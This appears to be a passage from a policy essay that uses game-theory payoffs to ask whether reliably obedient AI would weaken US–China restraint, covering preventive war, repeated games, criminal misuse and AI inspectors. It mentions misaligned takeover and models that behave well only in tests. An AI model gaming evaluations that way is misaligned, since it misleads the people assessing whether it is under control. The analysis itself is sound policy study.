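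These teams are careful only because disaster is possible. If their AI obeyed them no matter how carelessly they built it, they would have no reason to slow down, and their enmity would be as strong as before.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think winning the race is dangerous. A state that races alone might provoke a war or lose control of its AI, or the few people who command the AI might seize power at home. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its restrained rival gets 0. This is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

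Obedient AI would remove only the danger of losing control. Katzke and Futerman say that even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy that built it, for example by making a coup much easier. That risk may not restrain governments much, because although a coup would be a disaster for most Americans, the officials who decide whether to race may expect to be among those in command. Fear of war is a more dependable reason for restraint, since a war would threaten the officials too.

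They also give an example of how a frightened state might race anyway. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China can control it. So it chooses the 10 percent risk.

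An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 9 percent would change that decision. But if American engineers had solved the control problem, building would carry no risk by this calculation, and even a 1 percent chance of Chinese cheating would make an agreement look worse than racing. Fear of its own AI can therefore give a state reason to accept imperfect inspections, and without that fear it would need another reason.

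Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control must seem before a state would rather pause than race. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. By their formula, two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race could sustain a mutual pause only if losing control were at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. If the loser kept 30 percent of the benefits, the threshold would fall to about 0.8 times.

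A smaller prize can therefore partly replace fear as a reason to hold back. In the illustrative game, if the payoff from racing alone were 5 instead of 10, two states that trusted each other would hold back even at p = 0. The prize might be that small if spies could copy the winner's model within weeks, or if the loser could still protect itself with nuclear weapons.

### When war takes the place of runaway AI

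The formula 10 − 40p applies to any kind of disaster, with p as its probability. Suppose AI always obeys but racing carries a 12 percent chance of a ruinous war. A state that races alone then gets 5.2 on average, less than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint, so restraint is stable if the two sides trust each other. If the chance of war is only 5 percent, racing alone brings 8, and the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma again.

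Some published models already combine several disasters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a single probability for loss of control, war between the racing powers and catastrophic misuse. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon include the same three in the shared harm from accelerated development. In their model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating is greater than the shared harm, and an assurance game if it is smaller.

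Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second, and that accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. The extra chance is worth 2. If the shared cost of accelerating is 3, careful development can be stable. But if the control problem accounts for two-thirds of that cost and engineers solve it, the remaining cost is 1, and both countries accelerate. So once the control problem is solved, other shared risks can sustain cooperation only if they are large enough to outweigh the gain from accelerating.

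*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways a race could end in catastrophe. One is a takeover by misaligned systems. The other four could happen even if AI obeyed its owners: misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that societies can't absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. In the last case, each system does what its owner wants, but companies and governments keep delegating more to AI because their competitors do, until people decide so little that they have lost control.

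The risk of preventive war is the most direct substitute for loss of control as a shared reason to cooperate. A government that expected its rival to gain unbeatable AI might attack first, and it would have at least as much reason to do so if that AI obeyed its owners as if it didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a war is more likely if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Katzke and Futerman add that secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because the leader gains little if rivals can steal its research, and rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack.

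Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger as a deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres, and that the prospect of sabotage should discourage such bids. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They also warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). But the threat of sabotage would make just as much sense if the risk of losing control were zero.

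Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the plan needed changes before it could deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. But they think a government might risk war if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

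Fear of war is also a less reliable reason for restraint than fear of runaway AI, because someone has to decide to start a war, while an AI system that escapes control does damage without any such decision. Once one state is racing, its rival may prefer falling behind to fighting a nuclear power, and the racing state may count on that.

### Playing more than once

Two rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can also sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate. Suppose they play the game repeatedly with p at 0, and each will race forever once the other has raced. A state that breaks the agreement gets 10 in that round and 3 in every later round, instead of 6 in every round.

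If a government values each round at a fraction d of the one before, restraint is worth 6/(1 − d) in total and racing is worth 10 + 3d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if d is 4/7 (about 57 percent) or more. A government that cares at least that much about the next round, relative to this one, can therefore keep the agreement even if it does not fear AI.

A round lasts as long as it takes to discover that the other side is racing and respond. Faster detection makes rounds shorter, so the next one matters more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly suggests that a cheater's chance of winning the race that follows may be close to even if the other side notices quickly, but much higher if it takes a long time to notice. Good inspections could therefore replace some of the restraint that comes from fear.

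This argument fails if undetected racing is sure to bring permanent victory. The winner would get 10 in every later round and nobody could punish it, so a state would race however much it cared about the future. If one round of undetected racing instead has a chance v of winning permanently, restraint holds if d(1 − v) is at least 4/7. A government that values the next round at 90 percent of this one would hold back only if v were below about 37 percent.

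Obedient AI would probably raise v, because a state can't win a lasting victory with a system that won't follow its orders. Obedient AI could therefore weaken restraint both by removing a shared danger and by making permanent victory more plausible.

Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the end of the game. In their model, countries that expect AGI to be many rounds away can cooperate if careful development brings greater rewards in the meantime. As AGI looks closer, those interim rewards matter less and the prize matters more. They also note a standard result that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma breaks down if both players know which round is the last. Neither has any reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Governments might therefore find it harder to cooperate if they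 agreed on when AGI would arrive than if they had no idea.

### The prediction that cooperation would collapse

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement during the early development of superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because each side could too easily break out of it or suspect the other of being about to do so. Hunter Ash, another sceptic of treaties, argued in 2026 that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. Ash thinks building superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that has held back can't retaliate later. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ash concludes that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

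The essay replies that a much lower chance of doom is enough if doom is much worse than winning is good. This is a good answer while AI might escape, but it fails if AI reliably obeys. The essay accepts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is low enough. Ash's argument and the essay's differ on the present danger, but they lead to the same forecast for obedient AI, at least if nothing else replaces the fear of doom.

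*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states are motivated only by rivalry. Each state values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Work on alignment slows a state down, so both states neglect it. If alignment work didn't slow them down, they would no longer neglect it, but they would still want to get ahead. If the multiple is 1, a limit that slows both equally leaves each as secure as before, so neither gains by agreeing to it. Real governments also care about cost, trade and the danger of war, so this is an extreme case.

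If obedient AI quickly brought new medicines and economic growth, both governments might prefer a fast race to mutual delay. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which two careful players get 59 each over the whole race, while two reckless players get 68 each, reduced in proportion to the risk of disaster. Recklessness is therefore worse for both only if that risk is above about 13 percent. Game theorists call the riskless version a deadlock, because both players prefer the outcome in which neither cooperates. The illustrative game rules out such a preference by assuming that mutual restraint is worth more than a race.

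China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said before the Beijing summit in May 2026 that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China. A government that trusted its AI would have less reason to delay using it, just as drivers who have checked their brakes may well drive faster.

But the prediction of collapse mainly concerns promises to slow AI development, which neither country has made to the other. Solving the control problem would remove one of the better arguments for making them. The two countries' existing agreements on talks, incidents and nuclear command require much less, and rivals can want such agreements even if they intend to keep racing.

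### What would be left

Many people who favour cooperation already ask for a narrow form of it. AI Safety in China reported that in May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and urged both sides to concentrate on specific areas where their interests overlap. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman named two such interests: keeping dangerous tools from non-state actors and avoiding an accidental conflict. Neither was predicting what would happen after engineers solved alignment, but most of what they ask for would still make sense then.

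Governments would still need crisis communication because they would still misread each other. In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how a state that only wants to be safe can frighten its neighbours. When it buys weapons for defence, they can't be sure of its purpose, so they arm in response. Abraham and colleagues note that the problem is especially bad when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Jervis thought it was worst when attacking was also easier than defending.

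AI fits this description well. Suppose the United States uses a model to look for flaws in the software that runs its hospitals. Any flaws it finds could also be used to attack Chinese hospitals that run the same software. Beijing can't tell from the search whether Washington intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. Making the model obedient doesn't help, because Beijing's doubts are about the people giving the orders. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes the same pattern in the AI race. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails.

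Some researchers therefore want developers to favour kinds of AI that help defenders more than attackers. Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether anyone can shift the balance this way. If it were possible, two rivals with obedient AI could become safer without trusting each other more, for example by fixing their own software faster than the other side could find new flaws.

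The two governments would also still want to avoid a nuclear war, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War, when neither faced a threat from uncontrolled AI.

### Criminals with obedient AI

An AI system that always obeyed its owner would obey a criminal who owned it. The United States and China would therefore still share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists even if the control problem were solved, and obedience might make that interest more urgent.

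The effect on criminal misuse would depend on who held the model. When a company runs a model on its own computers, the company is the owner and a criminal is only a customer. At present, customers can sometimes trick such models into helping with things the company has forbidden. A model that reliably followed the company's instructions would refuse, so better control would reduce this misuse if the company wanted to prevent it. With an open-weight or stolen model, however, the criminal gives the instructions. A reliably obedient model would not refuse them, make up its own goals or behave strangely during an attack, all of which can now hinder criminals.

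In her essay in Xiao and colleagues, Xiao warns that small groups or even individuals could gain "capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories", and says this would benefit neither country. A terrorist with an engineered virus would threaten both countries regardless of their relations, and neither government could protect itself alone if the terrorist could download the necessary model from the other country. The three aims of *Superintelligence Strategy* are to keep dangerous AI from such people, deter rivals and stay competitive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI. Solving alignment would still leave the risks from misuse and proliferation.

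A shared interest in preventing misuse doesn't guarantee that states will act on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a powerful open-weight model earns a country's companies 5, and that criminals then use it to do 3 in damage at home and 3 in the other country. A country that ignores foreign victims gains 2 by releasing the model. But if both countries release one, each earns 5 and suffers 6 in damage, so each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, except that criminals cause the damage instead of runaway AI. The countries would need an agreement not to release such models, and each would be tempted to break it.

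If the damage at home were 8, neither country would release the model, whatever the other did. Preventing the worst kinds of misuse therefore takes less trust between rivals than preventing the moderate kinds. A government that knew a model could help someone start a pandemic would have a selfish reason to restrict it. That government might still benefit from the other country's advice on how to recognise such a model, which is fairly easy to give.

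The United States and China probably share a stronger interest in preventing biological attacks than cyberattacks, because an infectious disease is hard to aim at one country, while hackers can choose their victims. A government may tolerate or quietly employ criminals who attack only foreigners. If Beijing thought a gang was hurting American companies and sparing Chinese ones, it would have less reason to help stop it, and the same would be true of Washington if the targets were reversed.

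The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as misuse. Both would count using AI to attack a hospital, but Beijing might also count using it to help people evade Chinese censorship, which many Americans would call a good use. An agreement limited to mass-casualty weapons and attacks on essential services would avoid most of this dispute.

A shared interest in preventing malicious use of AI by non-state actors could help preserve other forms of cooperation. Katzke and Futerman mention in a footnote that states may want strong inspections of AI development for this reason, even if they don't need inspections in order to trust each other. Inspectors who checked whether companies protected their models from thieves would learn something about how many chips those companies had and what they were training. Governments that had stopped fearing a loss of control over AI might keep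 such inspections to guard against terrorists, though each would worry that the other was using them to spy.

### Promises a state could keep

Controllable AI might also make some cooperation easier. A government can't reliably promise that its AI will stay out of another country's nuclear command system if it isn't sure the AI will obey an order to do so. If the AI reliably obeyed, the government would at least be able to keep that promise.

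Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. It might also be less prone than human officials to misread a rival. They add that states could also use binding commitments to coerce rivals. A state that could program an unstoppable response to some act, and prove it had done so, might frighten its rival into concessions.

At p = 0, both states in the illustrative game can keep a promise of restraint, but both gain by breaking it. A leader can order an obedient system to leave a rival's satellites alone on Monday and attack them on Tuesday. To bind the leader, the system would have to refuse the second order, so the most useful AI for keeping promises might be one that its owner had deliberately made unable to obey certain commands. Katzke and Futerman argue, for domestic reasons, that a superintelligence would need principles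 that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a country's defences. An AI inspector could in principle help by examining a data centre's records, reporting only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then erasing its memory of what it had seen, which a human inspector cannot do.

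But an AI inspector that reliably obeyed either government could spy for it or approve whatever it wanted approved. The two countries would need to build the inspector together or examine it so thoroughly that neither could give it secret instructions. Better alignment techniques would help only if outsiders could check whose instructions a system followed. If they could, there would be good reasons to accept the hopeful view. Without such checks, an honest government could use obedient AI to keep its word, but its rivals would have no way to tell that it was honest.

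### If one side thinks alignment is solved first

The two governments are unlikely to conclude at the same time that AI has become controllable, and the most dangerous period may be when only one of them believes it is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike, and Roussel and colleagues leave to future work the case where the two disagree about how bad losing control would be.

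In the illustrative game, each state acts on its own estimate of p. Suppose American officials think their engineers have nearly solved the problem and put p at 0.02, while Chinese officials still put it at 0.2. Washington expects 9.2 from racing alone, so it races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that Washington will race, and racing too gives it −3.6 while holding back gives it −6. Both therefore race, even though Beijing still thinks the risk is high. The result would be the same if Beijing were the confident side.

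Suspicion alone could have this effect. If Beijing thought there was a 70 percent chance that Washington had secretly become confident, it would not trust Washington enough to hold back at p = 0.2, and it would race even if American officials were as frightened as Chinese ones. A government that had solved the problem would also have a reason to hide it, because if fear kept its rival holding back, it could race alone and get 10 instead of 3.

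The confident side might also be wrong. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to everyone. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent, and each of two governments independently has a one-in-five chance of misjudging it as low enough to justify racing. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 36 percent. With five developers, it is 67 percent. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success in aligning AI would make governments complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence.

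If the confident side is right that its own AI is safe, it still has a reason to cooperate, because its rival's AI may not be. A system that escapes from a Chinese laboratory working in haste could harm Americans, so Washington might want to give Beijing its alignment methods even while racing against it. A serious drawback is that the methods would also make Chinese weapons more dependable. Beijing might also suspect that the methods contained a hidden flaw, or that the offer was a way to learn how its laboratories worked.

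Shared tests would make such a gap in beliefs less likely. If American and Chinese engineers agreed in advance on what evidence would show that a system was under control, their governments would be more likely to change their minds at the same time. But if a model behaved well only in tests, both governments could wrongly conclude that p had fallen to zero, and both would then race while the danger remained.
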